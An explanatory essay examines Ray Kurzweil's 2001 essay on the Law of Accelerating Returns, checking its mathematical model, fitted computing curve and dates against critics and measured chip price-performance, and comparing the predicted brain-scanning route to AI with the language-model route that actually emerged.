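# Kurzweil's "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001) as a forecasting framework

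## What does the essay claim, and how does it derive its dates?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is an essay by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition. He argues that technology improves exponentially, that the rate of improvement itself keeps rising, and that both follow from a general law that also covers biological evolution. He uses past computer speeds and prices to project when $1,000 will buy as much computation as one human brain performs, and when it will buy as much as all human brains combined. He expects this to lead to what he calls the Singularity, technological change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history.

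The essay began as a summary of a book that Kurzweil had not yet published. J. R. Molloy copied it to an internet mailing list on 24 February 2001, in the message *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* (2001), under the heading "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis". Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net published it under its present title on 7 March 2001, though the copy in his online archive is dated January 2001. Kurzweil had worked out the law itself during the 1990s and named it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The summarised book came out as Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, and he treats it as the fuller statement. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had attacked his forecast while citing only the essay.

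### Moore's law, exponentials and S-curves

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known case of exponential growth in technology. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each unit of time, so the doubling time stays the same. Kurzweil illustrates it with the story of an inventor who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly one large field's worth, and the full board needs 18 million trillion. Kurzweil estimated that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them at the middle of the board in 2001.

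An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens as a method nears its limit. Its early part looks almost exactly like an exponential, and much of the dispute over Kurzweil's law stems from that resemblance.

### The argument

Kurzweil's argument starts from feedback, in which an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods of one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. The first primitive cells took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand. Once a species could make tools and record how it made them, technology continued the process faster than DNA could. Computing is the clearest example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time of Kurzweil's 2004 restatement, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, they used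 each generation of computers to work out many of the details of the next.

In a second feedback, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and part of that spending goes into improving it further. The first feedback alone would produce ordinary exponential growth, but with the second added, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is called double exponential growth, and it means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

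Kurzweil accepts that any particular method eventually stops improving. He calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and says each paradigm follows its own S-curve. When the curve begins to flatten, pressure builds for a replacement and research money moves towards it. In his example, engineers around 1960 could shrink vacuum tubes no further and still hold the vacuum, but by then transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. On this view, the long exponential is a chain of S-curves joined by paradigm shifts.

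His main evidence comes from computing, where Kurzweil counts five paradigms since 1890:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those of the 1890 US census
- relay machines, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
- machines with separate transistors, which served the first space launches
- integrated circuits

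Moore's law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's five computing paradigms, and he expected it to end by 2019. To compare all five, he needed a measure that did not depend on transistors, so he used price-performance, the number of calculations per second that 1,000 constant dollars buys. He plotted 49 "famous" machines on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but the points curved upward. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

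### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the "paradigm-shift rate", doubles about every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

If the rate of progress in 2000 is one year per calendar year and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. Counting every decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for the century. Kurzweil very probably counted this way, because the same method yields another of his figures, a century of progress in 25 calendar years (20 + 40, plus five years at a rate of 8). But the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. A continuous sum, the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, gives about 14,800 years, which is the same order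 of magnitude, and a century of progress then takes 30 years instead of 25.

The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the following twenty years' worth only seven. Bess continues the series. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years, so progress would be infinite by 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, successive batches of twenty years' worth take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total stays finite at every date. The objection therefore applies more to Kurzweil's illustration than to his rule. A worse problem for the rule is that nobody has said what the unit of progress is.

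### The mathematical model

Kurzweil backs the computing curve with a small model. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

In the essay's model, knowledge (W) helps people build more powerful computers, which then add to knowledge faster. Substituting V = C1·W, where V is computing power, into dW/dt = C2·V gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so its growth is exponential. Computing power also grows exponentially because it is proportional to knowledge.

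He then adds N, the spending on computation, which grows exponentially at a rate a. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V. With k standing for the constants,

dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W

The growth rate of W is k·e^(at), which is itself an exponential. The solution is

W = W0·exp((k/a)(e^(at) − 1))

This is a true double exponential, so the verbal argument about two feedbacks holds up, given its assumptions.

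Kurzweil gives a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises linearly with time, so V grows faster than an exponential but slower than a double exponential. The error does not affect his dates, because he took them from a separately fitted curve that is a double exponential.

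The result depends much more on the assumption of strict proportionality. If spending is constant and dW/dt = k·W^p, W grows exponentially only when p = 1. If p is below 1, W eventually grows polynomially, as t^(1/(1−p)). With p = 1/2, for example, it grows as t², and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite time, t = W0^(1−p)/((p−1)·k).

Kurzweil does not estimate p, but he calls proportionality (p = 1) a conservative assumption because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If they do, p exceeds 1 and the model predicts infinite computing power at a finite date, although he insists that growth rates stay finite. A p below 1 seems at least as likely, since engineers tend to make the easy improvements first. In that case, even exponentially growing spending produces only ordinary exponential growth, at a rate that tends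 to a/(1−p), rather than double exponential growth.

### From the curve to the dates

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second per 1,000 dollars = 10^(6.00·(3.4^((year − 1900)/100)) − 11)

The exponent is −5 for 1900, so 1,000 dollars bought enough computing power for one calculation in a little over a day. It is 9.4 for 2000, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling time on the curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and would reach about eight months by 2050.

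The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the model. In the model, rising spending makes the growth rate rise, but in the fitted curve the spending term grows only 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Actual spending grew far faster. Kurzweil describes an industry that went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than a trillion dollars. Either most of the extra spending produced very little extra knowledge, or the model does not describe what happened. It seems safest to treat the curve as an empirical fit to 49 points, and not to trust it more because of the theory.

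To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the human brain's computing power. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For ten billion brains, the total is 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. With these two figures, the curve reproduces all four of his dates.

| Capacity | Price | Calculations per second needed per 1,000 dollars | Date |
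|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 1,000 dollars | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| One human brain | one cent | 2 × 10²¹ | 2037 |
| All human brains | 1,000 dollars | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| All human brains | one cent | 2 × 10³¹ | 2059 |

From 2000 onward, Kurzweil changes his unit to the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this change is equivalent to about six years of progress.

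Kurzweil also remarks that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the dates by only a few years. On his curve this is roughly right. If a brain needed ten times as much computation, the price would fall to 1,000 dollars about three years later, and if it needed a thousand times as much, this would happen in 2032. But this robustness depends entirely on the curve. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, one brain for 1,000 dollars would arrive around 2028, and all human brains for 1,000 dollars around 2068, nineteen years later than on his curve. The acceleration hardly affects the first date but heavily affects the later ones. All of these dates are for hardware, which Kurzweil says is necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain.

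### Where 2045 comes from

The date most people associate with Kurzweil, a Singularity in 2045, comes from his 2005 book rather than this essay. The research group AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In this calculation, 1,000 dollars buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world by then spends 10¹² dollars a year on computation, so each year's new machines add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because human capability has not yet expanded enough. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production comes to a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which Kurzweil judged a profound enough change to call the Singularity.

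AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion, when machines would match the whole of humanity more than a decade earlier. It also notes that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with the total stock of brains, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. The hardware figures also grow much faster than the curve in the essay, since going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years requires a doubling every five months. They fit the curve only if one starts from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, which is a thousand times higher than 10¹⁷.

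### Four handovers and a rate without a unit

The essay's evidence that another method will always be ready is the four transitions between its five paradigms. Feedback explains why engineers look for a successor, but not why one should be available at a competitive price before the old method stalls. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepts a version of this point, writing that before extending an exponential trend, one has to make sure that the paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate. The forecast therefore depends on particular technologies. His candidates in 2001 included three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing.

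After four successful handovers, Laplace's rule of succession, a crude textbook formula for such cases, gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next one succeeds and a 5 in 8 chance that the next three all do. At the historical pace, the 2059 date would require about three. Even these estimates may be too high, because computing is a field in which the handovers are known to have worked. The LessWrong article *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking by leaving out the many technologies that have broken the law.

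The claim about the paradigm-shift rate is weaker because the rate has no agreed measure. One can count transistors or calculations per dollar, but there is no standard way to decide whether the wheel and the World Wide Web each count as one paradigm shift. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil relied on fifteen lists of milestones in cosmic, biological and human history. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened, both on logarithmic scales, and got a nearly straight line.

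The lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became a severe critic. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that one of his fourteen lists came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He drew on the other twelve for both. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the earlier ones.

Another problem is that a straight line on this kind of graph means each interval is a roughly fixed fraction of the time left until the present, so the milestones cluster at whatever date the author calls "now". Someone drawing the graph in 1900 could have found a singularity in 1900. Kevin Kelly made a similar criticism in "The Singularity Is Always Near", on his site The Technium. Kurzweil replied that it is not valid to extend such a line into the future, and that the graphs show only that acceleration has occurred. This is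 a fair answer, but it means the graphs cannot support his claim of a doubling every decade. For that he points to a different chart, which shows how many years successive inventions took to spread.

### Modis on S-curves, and Kurzweil's answer

Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Growth follows the logistic function, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, writes it as

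X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

where M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness. Far below M this is practically an exponential, so a good exponential fit to early data says little about what comes later. Modis applies the same thought to the double exponential. Price-performance is performance divided by price. If each follows a logistic, their ratio need not be a double exponential at all, and with some parameters it grows more slowly than a simple one.

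Modis is less convincing when he estimates the ceilings. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth becomes explosive. Modis correctly replies that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. He then uses his own judgement to locate knees in world population, US oil production and Moore's law, finds them at 3 to 28 per cent of the ceiling, and concludes that computers have less than a hundredfold growth left after 2045. One of the three cases, Moore's law, already depends on an assumed end date. Estimating the ceiling of a young S-curve can also go as badly wrong as extending an exponential, and Modis's own record is poor. In the 2012 chapter he put the ceiling for internet use outside the United States and the European Union at 33 per cent of the population, to be reached in ten years, although he allowed for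 another wave later. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

Modis's argument about the transitions between curves is stronger. In *There will be no singularity* (2011), he grants that a new S-curve may start where the old one ends, but says that such cascades include periods of slow growth between curves. The cascade as a whole can also follow a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Modis gives the example of the stable chemical elements, which chemists discovered in four waves over three centuries until none were left to find.

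Kurzweil anticipated the point about limits. He says that rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until food and space run out, but that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". One resource is the process's own growing order, meaning the better tools that each stage leaves to the next. The other is the "chaos" around it, which comes from mutations in biology and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. Matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but he calculates that civilisation will not approach it this century.

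Distant physical limits leave room for growth but don't determine its pace, and Kurzweil's dates depend on both. A ten-year lull between two paradigms would be consistent with those limits but would delay every later date by about a decade. His reply to Modis therefore has to rely on overlap, with each new method already earning money in some niche before progress in the old one levels off, as the transistor did in portable radios.

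## Has computing followed the predicted curve?

Until the mid-2000s, the price-performance of computing stayed fairly close to the curve Kurzweil published in 2001. Since then it has improved at half the predicted rate or less. In 2025 the best-value AI chips offered about as much computation per dollar as the curve predicted for 2019, and the gap is still growing.

### The dispute over the historical data

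Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law had never been valid. By his count, the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, then every 33 months, and then every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, would have put nearly 1.5 billion transistors on a chip by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

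These figures do little to weaken the two-year version of the law. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or about one every two years. Tuomi showed that progress was uneven and that people quoted the law carelessly, but he claimed a good deal more than that.

Tuomi's price data bear more directly on Kurzweil's argument. Economists had estimated that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 18 per cent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 per cent from 1989 to 1994, and 41 per cent from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concluded that the cost of computing had never halved every 18 months. His conversion is wrong because those are the times a quantity growing at these rates would take to double, whereas a price falling at these rates halves in 42, 20 and 16 months.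 His data therefore show an accelerating decline, with prices halving in less than 18 months by the late 1990s. Tuomi also cited a much lower estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes, of 17 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000.

Kurzweil replied in September 2003 that the relevant measure is computation per dollar, which transistor counts capture only in part. His reply answers the point about transistors but does not settle the disagreement over prices.

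William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, went a long way towards settling this question. He gathered data on 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers, and worked out the cost of a standard amount of calculation on each. From 1969 to 2005 this cost fell by about 51 per cent a year, while most price indexes for computers fell by roughly 20 to 40 per cent (all his rates here are logarithmic). Nordhaus explains that the indexes track the prices of components instead of performance, and that buyers pay for much besides computing. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor. His measure is better for assessing a claim about calculations per dollar.

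The record of computing costs supports Kurzweil on speed but not on smooth acceleration. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by only 0.6 per cent a year before the mid-1940s, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas Kurzweil has price-performance doubling every three years from 1910. Nordhaus places a sharp break around 1944, and a smooth curve drawn through the flat stretch before it and the steep one after it will show steady acceleration whether or not there was any. After the break, the cost fell by 45 per cent a year in the first decade, then by 43, 36 and 22 per cent a year in the next three, before the rate jumped to 74 per cent in 1985–95 and eased to 61 per cent.

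Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, put the choice of curve to a statistical test. They used six long series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, with and without cost, and kept only the record-setting technologies. A constant growth rate failed in all six. A hyperbola with shrinking doubling times fitted better, and so did two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. Kurzweil's double exponential came third in what they call a very close race. The hyperbola has the form

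y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), with λ below zero

and becomes infinite at a finite date, just as Kurzweil's model does when p exceeds 1. The fitted curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge wildly afterwards. The record could therefore show that growth had sped up since the nineteenth century, but it gave very little guidance on what would happen next.

### Doubling times since 2001

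The research group Epoch AI measured 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs carry out many simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks, and they became the standard hardware for AI. The number of 32-bit operations per second that a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference is not statistically significant. Over the fifteen years, the main trend amounts to about a 70-fold improvement, compared with 26,000-fold on Kurzweil's curve.

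A 2026 estimate by Epoch AI covers the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divides their combined peak performance by the total spent on them in constant dollars, so widely sold chips count for more. To compare chips that work at different precision, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Price-performance on this measure grew by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

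| Period | Hardware | Measured doubling time (years) | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
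| 2006–21 | GPUs (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2023–25 | AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Between 1945 and 2006, the periods when computing improved faster than Kurzweil's curve and the periods when it improved more slowly nearly cancel out. Nordhaus's rates add up to an improvement of about 12.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 11.5 on the curve. The large shortfall comes after Kurzweil made the forecast, with a doubling time of 1.7 years, which his curve had already reached by about 1972.

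The cost-effectiveness of single chips has also risen more slowly than the curve. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. The curve rises more than 700-fold over the same nine years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports faster rates, but for performance per chip rather than per dollar. It covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, chosen because they are by far the most widely used chips for AI. Performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit, while release prices doubled about every five years. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar doubled roughly every 2 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every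 2.5 years for 32-bit, close to Epoch AI's results.

### The curve's figure for 2025

For 2025 the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars. The best value that Epoch AI lists is Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for neural networks, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. For 1,000 dollars, that makes

3.6 × 10¹² × 1,000 / 8 = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second

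which is about 110 times short. Kurzweil used constant dollars, though, and 1,000 dollars in 2000 had the buying power of almost 1,900 in 2025. Allowing for this cuts the shortfall to about 60 times. The curve passes through that level in 2019.

Eight-bit arithmetic suits this comparison, although scientific computing normally uses 64 bits, because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward are for neural-network calculations, which need little precision. Counting four-bit operations would halve the shortfall again. But engineers can't keep halving precision for long, because a 32-bit number allows only five halvings before one bit is left.

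In other respects the comparison makes the forecast look better than it should. Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chip and leaves out the server around it, whereas Kurzweil's historical points were whole machines. Epoch AI also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought less than half as much computing as a dollar spent on the TPU v6e.

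Kurzweil's formula predicts 10¹⁶ operations per second per 1,000 dollars for 2023, more than a hundred times what one graphics card from that year delivered. The card, the AMD RX 7600, cost 269 dollars and performed about 22 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or some 8 × 10¹³ per 1,000 dollars. Some people who have updated Kurzweil's chart nevertheless see no shortfall. A LessWrong post, *Super Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price*, adds this same card and finds the trend "essentially unabated" since 1900. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), writes that price-performance has doubled every year for 35 years. The gap is hard to see on the chart because the vertical axis covers some twenty orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold error takes up only a tenth of its height.

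Kurzweil's own later figures also fall short of the essay's prediction, although they still show enormous growth since 1939. He extended the chart to 2023 for his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). When he presented it, he put a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar and a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion. The Google figure is about one-eightieth of what the 2001 formula gives for 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

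The essay predicted that 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005), Kurzweil halved his estimate of that computing power but kept the date. At the TPU v6e's price, 1,000 dollars still buys only 1/44 of the 2001 estimate and 1/22 of the 2005 one. If price-performance keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, those gaps will close between about 2033 and 2035.

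The 2024 book uses a lower estimate for the brain, about 10¹⁴ operations per second. By that standard, 1,000 dollars did buy one brain's worth of computation in 2023, but only because the estimate had fallen 200-fold since 2001. A change of that size would move the date by only a few years on Kurzweil's curve, but by about thirteen years at the measured rate.

### Moore's law, the sixth paradigm and supercomputers

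Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, but it has slowed instead. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon, and its Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion on two. The number of transistors per chip still doubled every two years, but the number on each piece of silicon took about four years to double. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's chips were approaching the largest area that the manufacturing equipment can print, so the company began to join two pieces together.

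In the essay, Kurzweil wrote that the obvious next step was to build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he described it as "massively parallel computing in three dimensions". The parallel part was a good forecast. Clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s because faster chips produced more heat than they could shed, so designers put many processing cores on each chip, and modern GPUs have many more.

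Chipmakers have used the third dimension mainly in memory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips, since 2016. The processors are still mostly flat silicon, and nanotube processors remain laboratory devices. GPUs are integrated circuits, so by Kurzweil's definition the fifth paradigm is still running. The period after 2006 looks like one of Modis's slower stretches between S-curves, although a doubling every two years or so is still very fast.

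The supercomputer forecasts were more accurate. In 2001 IBM planned a machine, Blue Gene, to perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, and Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match his estimate for one brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, by 2010. The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest machines by their speed on 64-bit arithmetic. Blue Gene/L reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in 2005, and no machine passed 10¹⁵ until IBM's Roadrunner in 2008. The leader at the end of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached 2.6 × 10¹⁵, about an eighth of the brain estimate. Tianhe-2 passed that estimate in June 2013.

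Three years is a small error for a forecast of this kind, and part of the error comes from a difference in units, since 64-bit operations are much more demanding than the calculations Kurzweil had in mind. A forecast for supercomputers is also easier to meet than one for a $1,000 machine, because if chips improve more slowly than expected, a government can buy more of them.

### What the extra spending bought

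AI companies have done the same on a far larger scale. Epoch AI's figures, added together, show that quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about 3.8 billion dollars at the start of 2023 to 60 billion at the end of 2025, nearly 16-fold. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the new chips in the last quarter had about 40 times the total computing power of those in the first. Most of that growth came from higher spending. On average, the computing power of each quarter's new chips grew about 3.8-fold a year, though growth slowed to about 2.8-fold during 2025. Even that is faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Kurzweil's curve gives for 2025, but his curve describes how much computing power a fixed sum buys.

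Electricity use has grown as well, although energy efficiency is improving faster than price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rated power of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only about every 15 years. Combined with their performance figures, this implies that 16-bit computation per watt doubles roughly every 1.6 years. If other AI chips improved at a similar rate, the power needed to run each quarter's new chips still rose about twelvefold between early 2023 and late 2025.

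Taken literally, Kurzweil's model makes the growth rate of price-performance proportional to spending, so 16 times the spending should mean a growth rate 16 times as high. Chip designs take years to reach the market, and AI chips are only part of the computing industry, so one should not expect faster growth immediately. But spending has risen for decades, and price-performance now takes longer to double than it did in the 1990s.

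Research suggests this is because progress now takes more researchers and more expensive factories. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling transistor density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip plant doubles every three years.

The Bloom figure also gives a rough value for p, the exponent that Kurzweil assumed to be 1. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 per cent a year, while transistor numbers kept doubling about every two years. If research effort stands in for spending and transistor numbers for computing power, the long-run growth rate of computing power is a/(1 − p), where a is the growth rate of effort. Solving for p gives about 0.8.

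Although 0.8 is close to 1, the difference changes the forecast completely, because at 0.8 the doubling time shortens only if the growth rate of research effort rises. To match the curve's 0.9-year doubling time for 2025, research effort would have to grow by about 16 per cent a year instead of 7, and by more each year after that.

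## Has machine intelligence arrived by the route and at the dates the essay gave?

Machines gained broad abilities in the early 2020s, roughly when Kurzweil expected. They did so mainly by learning from text, which was his second choice of route, and engineers never needed the detailed brain map he was mostly counting on. His 2029 date for human-level AI now looks plausible or even late, but it did not come from the essay's curve.

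### Copying the brain, or teaching machines to read

Kurzweil thought the best way to get the software for a brain-scale machine was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would begin by cutting a frozen brain into thin slices and recording the neurons, connections and neurotransmitters in each. By around 2030 they would have nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells. Billions of them would scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. He expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and synapses in the 2020s.

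Engineers would then work out what each region computes. Kurzweil's example was Lloyd Watts's simulation of part of the auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil thought engineers could do this for the whole brain because the genome holds only about a billion bytes. He estimated that, without the genome's repetition, the brain's initial design takes up about 100 million bytes, the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He thought experience then makes each brain more than ten million times as complex as that design.

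The other route was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. Kurzweil predicted that computers would read with understanding by the 2010s and could then work through the world's books and journals. A machine that had learned a skill could pass it to any other machine as a file, so he expected machines to surpass humans soon after matching them. He also predicted that total machine thinking would exceed the human total before 2030.

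### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get human-level software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate one, or build an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself), and that duplicating a brain takes knowledge of how its parts behave as well as a scan of where they are. AI research did not seem to them to be speeding up either.

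They mainly argued that a "complexity brake" slows both brain science and AI. Understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", they wrote in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), because each closer look reveals more variation. This challenges the feedback in Kurzweil's law, where each advance makes the next one easier. In his mathematical model, it would mean an exponent p below 1.

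AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves offered no measure of progress in either field. Without one, it is hard to say whether slow progress and a long way to go rule out machine intelligence by a particular date.

Kurzweil replied a week later. He answered the complaint that his law is not a law of physics by saying that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the predictable result of many unpredictable events. To show that software improves, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which got much of its knowledge from 200 million pages of text rather than from hand-written rules.

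Kurzweil again used the genome to answer the complexity brake, now putting its size at 50 million bytes after compression. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs. This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit is unique, but a weaker argument that scientists will soon understand the design. A genome works only through the cells that read it and the long process of growth they carry out, so even a short one can be very hard to decipher.

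The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) took a third position in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the Singularity does not depend on understanding.

### What worked

Developers train a large language model by repeatedly having it predict the next fragment of a text and adjusting billions of numerical weights to reduce its errors. They then train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers. None of this requires a theory of human cognition, and researchers can still explain only parts of how the finished models work. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that progress would have to wait for understanding. Building from scratch worked, though it was perhaps the approach they had the least faith in. Cannon was right that progress did not have to wait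 for understanding, but he expected brain scanning to take its place.

Kurzweil was largely right about his second route and roughly right about its date. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could summarise, translate and answer questions about texts without special training for each task, though it made many mistakes. But Kurzweil expected machines to learn to read and then to read everything, whereas language models learned to read by reading an enormous amount. He also thought highly detailed models of neurons were the promising direction, but today's networks still use very simplified ones.

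The code that defines and trains a large network is tiny compared with the weights that training produces, which parallels the genome argument. Kurzweil was right that a compact design plus a great deal of experience can produce something very complex, but the design did not have to be the brain's.

Brain mapping has made real progress but is far behind Kurzweil's schedule. In *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, so Cannon's idea works to some extent on a small scale.

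In *A Petavoxel Fragment of Human Cerebral Cortex Reconstructed at Nanoscale Resolution*, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped about a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole. The images alone took up 1.4 petabytes. Kurzweil had expected a scan of an entire brain to yield "thousands of trillions of bytes", which is a few petabytes. He meant the information extracted from the scan, but laboratories still have to collect and process the raw images.

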